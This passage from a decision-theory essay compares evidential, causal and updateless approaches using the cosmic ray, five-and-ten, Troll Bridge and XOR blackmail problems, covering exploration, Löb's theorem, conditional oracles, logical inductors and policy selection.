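However, she can't also have a probability *p* that the box is full. If she did, her probability of taking one box would have to be (*p* − 0.01) / 0.98, so a *p* of 1/2 would give her an even chance of taking one box. Hájek objects to gaps in an agent's probabilities that spread in this way. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then on this view he can't have a probability that she will worry.

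Levi accepts such consequences and goes further, arguing that a common version of Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. This version gives the predictor's accuracy as the probability that someone takes one box given that the predictor expected it. To work out the probability of a full box given that she takes one box, the agent also needs a probability for the prediction, and that would give her a probability for her own act. Levi concludes that evidential and causal theorists can't use this version against each other.

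Price's independence rule seems to lead to taking both boxes, since the contents of the opaque box are not an ordinary effect of the choice. But Price recommends taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem and sides with causal theorists in realistic cases. He starts from Lewis's view of chance, on which someone who knows a coin is fair should normally give heads a probability of 1/2, but not if she has a trustworthy crystal ball that shows how the coin will land. Price finds this hard to reconcile with Lewis's insistence on taking both boxes. He proposes that what we count as causation should depend partly on which conditional probabilities ought to guide an agent, so that a sufficiently uncanny predictor involves a strange kind of causation.

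If the evidence can show that choosing one box "causes" the million to be there, why can't it also show that taking the $100 "causes" a ray? An evidentialist could answer that the two sets of evidence come from different kinds of people. The predictor's record covers people who chose one box and people who chose both. But in a group where everyone settles on the $1, nobody who takes the $100 has chosen it, so their hospital bills aren't evidence of what happens to someone who decides on the $100 and gets it.

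If that answer is right, an evidentialist can take the $100 without changing her mind about Newcomb's problem. But Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that an agent's freedom to believe what she wants about her own acts lets her create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations between acts and states. He concludes that Newcomb problems are counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

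### A reliable observer

Suppose a reliable observer tells the deliberating agent that people like her take the $1. On Hájek's view, she now has a *q*, because she should adopt the probability of anyone she regards as an expert on a question, and he sees no reason to exempt questions about her own choice. Liu and Price consider a phone assistant that predicts its owner's choices from his habits. They grant that the phone can have a probability for what he will do, but argue that its forecast is not part of his deliberation because he is responsible for deciding. They would presumably treat the observer the same way.

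If Hájek is right, the effect depends on how reliable the observer is. Suppose the agent concludes that she has a 1% chance of settling on the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, taking the $100 still has a news value of about $99.90, so she takes it. But if a lapse of attention reverses one choice in a hundred, the news value falls to −$400 and she takes the $1.

The observer's forecast may also affect what she does. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the idea that full information about a free agent and her situation might not always be enough to predict her choice. For example, nobody can give a correct forecast to a contrary person who does the opposite of whatever she hears. By contrast, an evidential agent in the cosmic ray problem who trusts the observer enough will take whichever bill the observer forecasts, so a correct forecast doesn't show that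 the observer has any insight into her.

The observer can also cause trouble without telling the agent how likely she is to take either bill. Suppose the observer reports that, of 1,000 people like her who took the $100, 900 had been struck by a ray. If she applies that figure to herself, taking the $100 has a news value of $100 − $900 = −$800, and she takes the $1. Refusing to assign probabilities to her own acts doesn't protect her, because she has learned the conditional probability directly. A causal theorist can reply that taking the $100 doesn't attract rays. An evidentialist who wants to avoid that answer has to explain why an accurate statistic about people like the agent doesn't apply to an act she is free to choose.

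## Repairs that make the agent try both options

Some AI researchers model an agent as a program that can read its own code. Such an agent can hardly avoid having beliefs about its own acts, because it can work out what its code will do. These researchers change the agent's behavior rather than its beliefs. If the agent sometimes takes the $100 for no reason, a cosmic ray is no longer the only explanation when it does.

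### The five-and-ten problem

A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this five-and-ten problem to show how self-knowledge can lead an agent to get a trivial choice wrong. The program knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay it the value of the bill it takes. Like the agent who was certain that she would take the $1, a program that is certain it will take the $5 has no sound estimate of what it would get by taking the $10.

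An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can also go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems that no such proof should exist, but consider this sentence, which we can call S:

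If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0.

Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this about itself by studying its own code. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

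Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help the agent, because S is a theorem about it. They admit they rigged the example slightly by making the $10 the default and the $5 the response to a proof. An agent that looked for any proofs about payoffs, shortest first, would take the $10, since it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the surroundings become harder to predict. In a complicated enough world, the agent would find the spurious proof first.

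*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and speed. Such arguments therefore can't be ruled out just because real programs can't search through every proof.

### Doing what you can prove you won't do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair for agents that use proofs. Before the agent looks at payoffs, it checks whether it can prove that it will not do some act. If it can, it immediately does that act.

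The agent never has to carry out this threat if its logic proves only true statements. A proof that it won't take the $10 would make it take the $10, so the proof's conclusion would be false. No such proof exists, then, and the agent compares payoffs without knowing what it will do. The proof of S no longer works, because it relied on the agent being able to rule out taking the $10.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that, for one simple class of agents, only a method with the same effect as Nesov's rule is certain to work. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy, but the agents in this paper make a single choice.) For each act, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order until it can prove that the act leads to one of them. If it starts by testing whether the $5 bill pays $5 and whether the $10 bill pays nothing, it takes the $5.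 The only order that guarantees the best act, whatever the payoffs are, starts with the highest possible payoff for every act. Under that order, an agent that could prove it wouldn't do an act would give that act the highest score, which has the same effect as Nesov's rule.

Benson-Tilsen is not entirely happy with the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent does any act it assigns probability zero, but in one formal framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

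The cosmic ray problem shows that this rule isn't enough, because it prevents only complete certainty, and an agent that is nearly certain can still end up taking the $1. The agent already gives taking the $100 a probability of *ε*, so the rule never applies. Even if the rule covered the agent's decision rather than its action, an agent that started with a one-in-a-billion probability of deciding on the $100 would not trigger it, and would still take the $1.

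Demski and Garrabrant add that making an agent slightly uncertain about its own action may not block the spurious proofs. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same argument for the case in which it does.

### How much exploration is enough

A stronger repair, called exploration, makes the agent choose an option at random with a small probability, so that it sometimes takes every option. Let *δ* be the probability that exploration makes the agent settle on the $100, and suppose that it would otherwise settle on the $1. Then *δ* takes the place of the starting belief *q*, and for small probabilities the formula for a ray reduces to:

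P(ray | takes $100) ≈ ε / (ε + δ)

Suppose the ray probability is one in a million and the agent explores at a rate of one in a billion. In a billion choices, it takes the $100 about once by exploring and about 1,000 times because of a ray. The probability of a ray given that the agent takes the $100 is therefore about 0.999, so taking the $100 has an expected value of about −$899, and the agent keeps taking the $1.

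If the agent explores at a rate of one in ten thousand, then in a million choices it takes the $100 about 100 times by exploring and about once because of a ray. Given that it takes the $100, the probability of a ray is now about 0.01, so taking the $100 has an expected value of about $90. The agent therefore switches to the $100, and takes the $1 only when it explores or a ray strikes. Those explorations cost it about a cent per choice on average.

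The repair therefore works only if *δ* is above roughly 9.1*ε*, the tipping point for *q* in the original problem. The agent has to explore often compared with whatever else might make it take the $100.

The right rate is therefore hard to choose in advance, because it depends on the disturbance and the penalty. With a rate of one in ten thousand and a one-in-a-million ray, the repair fails once the check-up costs more than about $10,000. With a $1,000 check-up and the more common lapses from earlier, *δ* has to be above about 8% if lapses affect one choice in a hundred, and above 37% if they affect one in ten. An agent that explored each bill 37% of the time would be choosing at random about three quarters of the time.

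Exploration can also cause large losses in other decisions. An agent that takes a $10 million loss with probability one in ten thousand loses $1,000 on average each time it faces the choice. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski points out that if a button destroyed the world, an agent forced to explore would eventually press it. He prefers an agent that tries an option only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Such an agent might never try taking the $100, though, because it estimates that each trial costs $901 and is already practically certain of the result.

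The agent must also be unable to tell when it is about to explore. If it knows that it isn't exploring, it can disregard what happened when it was. Only a ray could then make it take the $100, so the probability of a ray, given that it takes the $100, goes back to 1. To make exploration unpredictable, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different act whenever it becomes too sure which act it will take. This is Nesov's rule with a threshold above zero. For the cosmic ray agent, the threshold would have to be above 9.1*ε* too.

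Exploration can mislead an agent even when it is well hidden. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A theft that comes from exploration may go well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-time anomaly. But if the agent learns that stealing is worthwhile and makes a habit of it, the interviewer will notice and won't hire it. The cosmic ray problem doesn't have this complication, because a $100 bill is worth $100 whether or not anyone could have predicted that the agent would take it.

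### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* solves the five-and-ten problem without actual exploration. Taylor observes that the belief "I always take the $5" is extremely unstable. While the agent is certain of it, it has no sound estimate of what taking the $10 is worth, but if it gives taking the $10 any probability, even one in a trillion, its estimate is exactly right. She uses this observation to define an evidential agent that always takes the $10.

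In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they couldn't compute themselves. Taylor's agent asks whether it has a better chance of winning given that it takes one act or given that it takes the other. (Utilities in her model are 0 or 1, and chances of winning stand in for the amounts between.) The answer determines what the agent does, which in turn determines whether the answer was right. She therefore needs an oracle whose answers are accurate about a world that contains those same answers. Her definitions build up to this in stages:

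- A conditional oracle is a function that gives an answer to every question of this type.
- A distribution over oracles gives each possible oracle a probability. It is fully mixed if every one of these probabilities is above zero. The agent's act depends on the answer it gets, so under a fully mixed distribution it takes each act some of the time.
- One distribution weakly leads to another if the second answers questions about the first accurately. If an act has probability zero under the first, the second may give any answer about it.
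- One distribution leads to another if one can approach the pair through a series of pairs in which the first distribution is fully mixed and weakly leads to the second. Taylor also allows averages of the distributions that one gets in this way.
- A distribution is reflective if it leads to itself.

The definition of "weakly leads to" still permits the bad belief, because if the agent never takes the $10, the oracle can give any answer about the $10, including one that makes the agent keep taking the $5. The next definition prevents this by requiring the answer to be a limit of answers that were accurate when the agent still occasionally took each bill.

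Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective distribution always exists. She also proves that under any such distribution, the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 with probability 1. Under every fully mixed distribution, the agent sometimes takes each bill and wins only if it takes the $10, so an accurate oracle always favors the $10. This holds for every distribution in the series, so it also holds at the limit, even though the agent never takes the $5 there. Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium from game theory, in which each player's strategy must remain good when everyone makes very rare mistakes.

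Her method for problems with more than two acts is less reliable. It splits the choice among several sub-agents, each of which takes an act or passes control to the next. She later acknowledged that this can go wrong. Suppose the first sub-agent can take nothing or pass control to the second, which chooses between a half chance of winning and a certain win. The second may choose the half chance because, in the nearby distributions, the first is more likely to take nothing if the second would choose the certain win. The first sub-agent's threat to take nothing thus affects the result even though it is never carried out.

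Taylor's observation doesn't hold in the cosmic ray problem if the agent conditions on the bill it ends up taking. Let *δ* be the probability that the agent settles on the $100 in one of the fully mixed distributions near the bad belief. The five-and-ten problem has no rays, so *ε* is zero, and *ε*/(*ε* + *δ*) is zero for every positive *δ*. In the cosmic ray problem, *ε* stays at one in a million while *δ* shrinks towards zero, so the ratio approaches 1 and the value of the $100 approaches −$900. Close to the bad belief, an accurate oracle always favors the $1. The bad belief is therefore reflective, and so is the belief that leads to the $100.

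In the five-and-ten problem, the rare occasions on which the agent takes the $10 are ordinary, so even one of them shows that the $10 is better. The rare occasions in the cosmic ray problem are usually harmful, and a few harmless ones among them make little difference.

Taylor's agent conditions on the output of its own program, so the result depends largely on when the ray strikes. If it strikes after the program produces its output, the agent is in effect conditioning on settling on a bill rather than on taking it, so it settles on the $100. If it strikes during the computation and changes the output, the agent can be stuck with the $1.

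### Agents that bet on their own output

Real programs can't consult oracles, and they don't immediately know every consequence of their own code. A logical inductor is a mathematical model of a reasoner in this position. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output, and improves them over time. Its probabilities are like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs, and the reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

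A logical inductor's estimates for an act can remain bad forever if the agent never does it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a market for the five-and-ten problem in which one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets that make the $10 look worse than the $5. A conditional bet is called off if its condition turns out to be false, so when the agent consults the prices and takes the $5, the bets about the $10 are called off. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round, and no other trader is rich enough to correct the price.

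Such a trader would do even better in the cosmic ray problem by betting that if the agent takes the $100, it will need a check-up. As long as the agent takes the $100 only when a ray has struck, the trader wins every bet that doesn't lapse. These wins sustain the bad price, whereas in the five-and-ten problem the bad price survives because it is never tested. If the agent explores by taking the $100 once in ten thousand times, and the ray probability is one in a million, the trader loses about 100 of every 101 bets that don't lapse, and the price of the $100 recovers.

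Exploration also works for logical inductors in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* adds a version in which the agent gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor has the same information as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. The agent's choice when exploring therefore doesn't affect the prediction, and taking the $10 always pays more. The agent learns to take the $10 and misses the large reward. This is equivalent to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who takes one box would object to this repair.

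*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* tries to limit the damage from unreliable estimates. In asymptotic decision theory (ADT), an agent chooses among hypotheses about how its act affects its surroundings. The agent checks each hypothesis against its conditional estimates, but multiplies any mismatch by the probability that it will use the hypothesis. A hypothesis that it almost never uses therefore passes the check, and the agent relies on the hypothesis's own predictions. This stops a rich trader from keeping the agent away from an option forever, but it departs from evidential decision theory because the agent ignores conditional probabilities where they are least reliable.

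### Troll Bridge

All these repairs work only if exploring an option is harmless in itself, which isn't true in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent would like to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and having the bridge blow up is worth −10. Demski, who has written about the problem at length, credits the result to Sam Eisenstat. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives its original mathematical form, without the troll.

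The agent reasons in a standard system of arithmetic, is certain of whatever it has proved, and can prove facts about its own code. With a small probability it explores. Otherwise, it does any act to which it gives probability zero, and if there is none, it does the act with the higher expected utility. The troll counts exploration as a bad reason for crossing. He also counts it as a bad reason if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero, since that happens only if the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning that the agent can prove a contradiction.

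Let B be the sentence "if I cross, the troll blows up the bridge". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose B is provable.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. I am certain of what I have proved, so I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
4. Then I am not crossing because it looked better. Either I am exploring, or I gave crossing probability zero.
5. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge.
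6. So if B is provable, B is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it stays where it is unless it explores. When it isn't exploring, it treats crossing as proof that its own reasoning is unsound.

The agent refuses to cross because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, not because it weighs a small risk that arithmetic is inconsistent against the benefit of crossing. It would still refuse if the explosion lost it a millionth of a unit instead of 10. A logical inductor might cross safely many times, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, then stop once it finds the proof. A comment on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* gives Troll Bridge as an example of how such agents can do badly when their surroundings respond to how they randomize.

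Like the Troll Bridge agent, the cosmic ray agent takes the better option as a sign that something has gone wrong inside it, but only if it starts with an extreme belief, which more exploration would correct. The Troll Bridge agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start, and more exploration causes more explosions instead of correcting it.

An agent that learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs is a closer match to the cosmic ray problem. If it starts out expecting good results from crossing, it crosses on purpose, the bridge holds, and its belief proves correct. If it starts out expecting bad results, it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes every time. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski regards this version as merely unfair to the agent. He is troubled instead by an agent that could apparently just cross but won't, whatever its starting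 belief.

### Ways across the bridge

One repair drops the assumption that the agent is certain of whatever it has proved. In one variant of a logical inductor, traders can bet only a limited amount, so even a proof of B might not raise the price of B enough to stop the agent. The third step then fails. Demski finds this unprincipled because in every other respect a reasoner does better by believing what it has proved, and only the troll would justify an exception.

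Another repair is to drop both exploration and the rule about acts of probability zero. The fourth step then fails, because a bad reason can no longer explain why the agent crosses. But exploration and the rule were there to block spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind, which become possible again without them.

A causal theorist can accept that the agent is certain of B and deny that this should stop it from crossing. On this view, what would happen if the agent crossed is a separate question from what follows logically from its crossing. Demski describes a permissive version in which an agent may have almost any beliefs about what its acts would bring about, as long as they match what happens when it does the act. The agent can then prove B, still expect 10 from crossing, and cross, so the argument's fourth step does not follow from its third. But Demski rejects this version because he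 thinks he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose causal expectations differ from its conditional ones.

He therefore looks for something in between. The agent would have two sets of expectations, causal and conditional, which agree in reality but may differ inside a supposition. Suppose both sets start with 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If the agent supposes that B is provable, the conditional value of crossing falls to −10, but the causal value can stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked better, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Supposing that B is provable therefore no longer leads to B, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. With no proof of B, the conditional value of crossing never actually falls, and the two sets still agree.

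This gives the right answer, but only because the example starts with the right numbers. Demski says he has not yet constructed such a theory. It would need rules that bring an agent's causal expectations into line with its conditional ones as it learns, without forcing the two to agree inside every supposition. An agent that never revised its belief that crossing is worth 10 would choose correctly in Troll Bridge, but it would also walk onto a bridge that really was about to explode.

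## Repairs that evaluate the decision or the policy

Exploration sometimes makes the agent choose badly. Another repair avoids this by changing the event she conditions on instead of her behavior. In the cosmic ray problem, that event could be her hand taking the $100, her deciding to take it, or her having a policy of taking it. Without the ray, these would always occur together, so it wouldn't matter which one she used.

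### Deciding on the $100 and taking it

An agent who conditions on her decision chooses the $100, as long as rays strike only after she has decided. Her decision then gives her no evidence of a ray, so whatever her starting belief, she calculates the same expected values as the functional agent, $100 − $1,099*ε* for deciding on the $100 and $1 − $901*ε* for deciding on the $1.

Levi requires that an option be something the agent is sure to carry out, which already favors conditioning on the decision. An evidentialist also gives up very little by making this change. She can keep her beliefs about herself and never has to choose at random. She still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's forecast is correlated with her decision as well as with her act.

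### The dispute over the check-up

LessWrong contributors Shminux and Chris Leong disagreed about whether this answers the problem or avoids it. In the problem, a ray makes the agent "do the opposite of what she would have done otherwise". Shminux took this to mean that she decides on one bill, reaches for it, ends up with the other, and realizes it afterwards. Shminux then compared trying to take each bill, leaving out the check-up because a ray is equally likely either way. Trying to take the $100 came out ahead as long as the chance of a ray was below 50%.

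Leong asked what general rule allowed Shminux to drop the $1,000, and whether that rule would still apply if the check-up cost $999 for someone who took the $1 and $1,000 for someone who took the $100. Leong also objected that the check-up is what makes the problem challenging, so a solution that leaves it out achieves little.

Shminux didn't need a rule for dropping the check-up. Leaving it in lowers the value of both decisions by the same amount, whatever it costs, so deciding on the $100 is better by $99 − $198*ε* either way. With Leong's unequal prices, the difference becomes $99 − $197*ε*, and the agent still decides on the $100.

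The other objection is stronger. The check-up deters the agent from taking the $100 only if she treats the bill in her hand as evidence of a ray, and Shminux doesn't treat it that way in the calculation. Shminux has given evidentialists a reason to condition on something other than the agent's action, but hasn't shown that an agent who conditions on her action would choose well. Shminux replied by asking what the disputed phrase means in terms of what the agent intends and what then happens. The question is fair because, on another reading, the ray changes what she intends.

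### A ray that alters the decision

Suppose the ray strikes while the agent is still thinking and makes her decide on the bill she would otherwise have rejected. She notices nothing unusual, and only a later scan reveals the ray. Let *q* be her probability that she would decide on the $100 if no ray interfered. The four cases are the same as in the original problem, except that she always takes the bill she decided on, so the original formula for the probability of a ray applies to deciding on the $100 as well as to taking it. If *q* is low enough, deciding on the $100 is a sign of a ray, so she decides on the $1 and the repair fails.

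Conditioning on what the agent would have decided without a ray would restore the favorable figures, but her actual decision doesn't determine what that would have been. If a ray has already struck, then without it she would have decided the opposite of whatever she decides now.

Conditioning on the decision removes the problem completely only if no ray can affect the decision. Suppose one ray in a hundred strikes during the decision and the rest strike afterwards. At *q* = 0, the early rays account for every decision to take the $100, so she still decides on the $1. The bad belief is harder to reach, though, because with a one-in-a-million ray her tipping point falls by a factor of a hundred, from 9.1 in a million to about 9.1 in a hundred million.

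A policy that she adopted beforehand does better, because a ray that strikes on the day is equally likely under any policy. An agent with *q* = 0 would choose as follows:

| She conditions on | Ray strikes after the decision | Ray strikes during the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a bill | $1 | $1 |
| Deciding on a bill | $100 | $1 |
| Having adopted a policy | $100 | $100 |

### Choosing a policy before the letter arrives

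Conditioning on the decision doesn't help in XOR blackmail, because once the homeowner has the letter, deciding to pay is as good a sign that she has no termites as paying is. Choosing a policy before the letter arrives does help.

In policy selection, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, an agent compares complete rules for responding to observations, picks the best one, and then looks up the action it assigns to her observation. They call such theories "updateless" because the agent picks the rule before she updates on what she has seen. Policy selection is one of two ideas behind the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The other, which functional decision theory shares, is to imagine one's algorithm producing a different output everywhere it runs. An evidential agent can adopt policy selection without the second idea.

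According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must make two changes. She must evaluate her decision rule instead of her decision, and she must stop conditioning on her observations. XOR blackmail shows why she needs both. Take 200 homeowners, of whom 100 would pay on receiving the letter and 100 would refuse, with one infested house in each group. These are the average results:

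| | Conditioning on the letter | Not conditioning on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the act | Pays: −$1,000; doesn't pay: −$1,000,000 | Pays: −$1,000; doesn't pay: about −$19,800 |
| Evaluating the policy | Would pay: −$1,000; would refuse: −$1,000,000 | Would pay: −$10,990; would refuse: −$10,000 |

An agent who evaluates policies but still conditions on the letter pays, because she compares only people who received one. An agent who sets the letter aside but still evaluates the act also pays, because the 99 people who hand over money all have sound houses, while two of the 101 others have infested ones. Only an agent who makes both changes refuses, because she compares all 100 people whose policy is to pay with all 100 whose policy is to refuse.

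Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which conditioning on an observation leads the agent to abandon a good policy. The agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. If she compares policies in advance, looking and then taking one box is as good as taking one box without looking. But if she compares them again after looking, she knows what the box contains, so she takes both. To be sure of taking one box, she has to choose without looking.

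### Paying to be bound

An evidential agent who has not yet received a letter knows that she will pay if one comes. When 1% of houses have termites, being someone who would pay costs her $990 on average, so she would spend up to $990 on a device that prevented her from paying. If the letter then arrived, she would try to get around the device. In the stock-trading version of the problem, an evidential system would spend up to $99.6 million in advance to stop itself from handing over $100 million.

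Soares and Fallenstein make this point mainly about causal agents, who would pay to commit themselves before someone copies or predicts them. They also say that evidential decision theory has a similar instability when an agent can modify itself. But causal and evidential agents would make commitments in different problems. In another of Everitt and colleagues' problems, an agent can sign a $300,000 contract that changes the prediction to one-boxing and penalizes her if she takes both boxes. An evidential agent has no use for the contract, because she would take one box anyway.

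In the cosmic ray problem, an agent who is sure she will take the $1 tomorrow would pay up to about $99 today for an arrangement that made her take the $100, as long as buying it wasn't a sign of a ray.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's willingness to pay for a commitment counts against her decision rule. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that when agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves, this shows that binding is useful, not that the theory is at fault. Meacham rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). He argues that letting the agent bind herself adds options and so creates a different problem, and that doing well in it doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. He would accept the excuse if no rule could do better without binding, but he offers one that can.

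### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham calls his rule cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. In the evidential version, she rates a strategy by:

CoEU(strategy) = Σ P₀(world | strategy) · U₀(world)

P₀ and U₀ are her initial probabilities and utilities, and conditioning on the strategy means assuming that she will follow it. She then does whatever the best strategy assigns to her present problem. She needs no willpower and no earlier plan. If her initial probabilities date from before the letter, she refuses the blackmailer without having bound herself to do so.

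Choosing a policy in advance can also protect an agent from a self-fulfilling prophecy that someone tells her. Suppose an honest friend with perfect information may warn her that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck. The friend gives this warning half the time if it would be true once given, and never otherwise. If the agent's policy is to heed the warning, she makes it true, so she takes the $1 half the time and averages about $50.50. If her policy is to take the $100 whatever she hears, the warning would be false, so she never receives it and gets about $100. An evidential agent who chooses between these policies in advance therefore decides to ignore such warnings.

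Meacham's formula doesn't help if the agent had the bad belief from the beginning. Suppose her initial probabilities make it almost certain that she will settle on the $1. If her acts are the bills she takes, then in nearly every world where she acts in accordance with "take the $100", a ray has struck. The strategy's value is close to −$900, so the formula still favors taking the $1. To get the result in the last row of the earlier table, she must condition on having adopted the strategy, whether or not she manages to carry it out.

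This also explains one of the consequences that Meacham admits are counterintuitive. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy to carry out is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory tells her to go, and she will probably drink. If she instead evaluated adopting the strategy, she would include her chance of failing at it and would stay at home.

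### Policies that turn out badly

An agent who follows the policy of refusing the blackmailer must sometimes refuse after receiving the letter, when refusing means that she has termites. Someone who became an evidentialist because she wanted her acts to be good news may wonder why she should now choose the act that is worse news.

The drawback is easier to see in what Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher can plant a virus that will cost a trading system $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus harms the researcher too, so he plants it only if he expects the system to pay. Suppose he misjudges one system in a hundred. A policy of refusing then loses $1.5 million on average and a policy of paying loses $99 million, so refusing is clearly better in advance. But a refusing system that he misjudges loses $150 million, knowing that it could have lost only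 $100 million. Meacham accepts a similar result in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an evidential agent who follows his rule leaves behind $1,000 that she can see.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* distinguishes plans that one could rationally choose in advance from plans that one could rationally carry out at each step. An ordinary evidential agent could rationally choose in advance to refuse the blackmailer, but could not rationally carry out that plan. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, questions whether rationality requires the two kinds of plan to coincide. He draws on Brian Hedden's view that a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than different people are. On that view, the woman with the letter has no obligation to do what would have suited her the day before. Agents who follow other theories can also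 have trouble keeping to their plans. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, on the assumptions behind the charge of inconsistency over time, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem.

Critics have also asked Meacham why it is reasonable for an agent to act on her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current probabilities, his critics are assuming the standard theory. He thinks we should judge his rule by whether its recommendations seem right. This is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but anyone applying the rule still has to know which probabilities count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first ones a person happened to have, and prefers those she ought to have with no evidence. It is hard to say what those would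 be, or what probability they would give to her settling on the $100.

### When the policy is itself a sign

Choosing a policy before the letter arrives removes the correlation that the predictor creates by choosing whom to write to, but not any correlation that already existed. Suppose people who grew up in damp old houses tend to be stubborn and tend to stay in those houses, which are more prone to termites. As a result, 3% of people with a policy of refusing have termites, compared with 1% of people with a policy of paying, even though neither policy affects whether a house has termites.

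An evidential agent who evaluates the policies in advance gives paying a value of −$10,990 and refusing a value of −$30,000. So she adopts the policy of paying and gives the predictor $1,000 whenever a letter comes. A much smaller difference in termite rates would have the same effect, since paying looks better whenever the rate among refusers is above 1.099%. She may be able to use the tickle defence. If she knows what sort of house she grew up in, and that fully explains the correlation, her choice of policy gives her no further evidence about termites. But if the cause is something she can't detect, she still pays.

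The cosmic ray problem can also recur when the agent chooses a policy. Suppose a ray can strike while she is adopting a policy and make her adopt the opposite one. Suppose also that she has always been sure she would adopt the policy of taking the $1 if no ray struck. Adopting the policy of taking the $100 would then be evidence of a ray, so she doesn't adopt it.

Meacham discusses a related version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's initial probabilities already settle what is in the boxes. An evidential agent then takes both boxes and stays poor even if she can bind herself. He doesn't count this against her theory, because she never expected to get rich by taking one box. The agent who adopts the policy of taking the $1 could say the same. Unlike the homeowner, who would once have paid $990 to stop herself from paying the blackmailer, this agent has never had a reason to bind herself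 to take the $100.

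## Does losing money show that a decision theory is wrong?

An evidentialist can accept that her theory recommends taking the $1 in the cosmic ray case without having to repair it. She can reply that the agent chose well given what the agent believed, and that the agent's probabilities were accurate. If the agent left $99 behind, the fault lies in the belief the agent started with, or in whoever supplied it, because a rule for choosing acts has to work with the beliefs an agent already has.

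Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, argues similarly about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. As Schwarz notes, functional agents take one box there and generally find $1,000,000 in it, while evidential and causal agents take both and find only the $1,000. Ahmed would still take both. He argues that an agent who can see what the boxes contain should compare herself with people who see the same thing, and that among those people, the ones who take both boxes get $1,000 more.

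By that standard, the cosmic ray agent should compare herself with people who share her belief. Those who take the $1 keep it, and those who take the $100 lose $900 overall. But this defence is awkward for evidentialists, because one of their best-known arguments is that their way of choosing makes people rich.

### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers usually leave the ordinary Newcomb's problem far richer, so they ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, Ahmed and Price (2012) argue that everyone can see in advance that one-boxing has the better average return. Following causal decision theory therefore means doing something that will foreseeably go worse.

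Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, finds two faults in this. One is that if an act's average return means the average among people who do it, then it equals the act's news value, so assuming that rational people maximize it amounts to assuming evidential decision theory.

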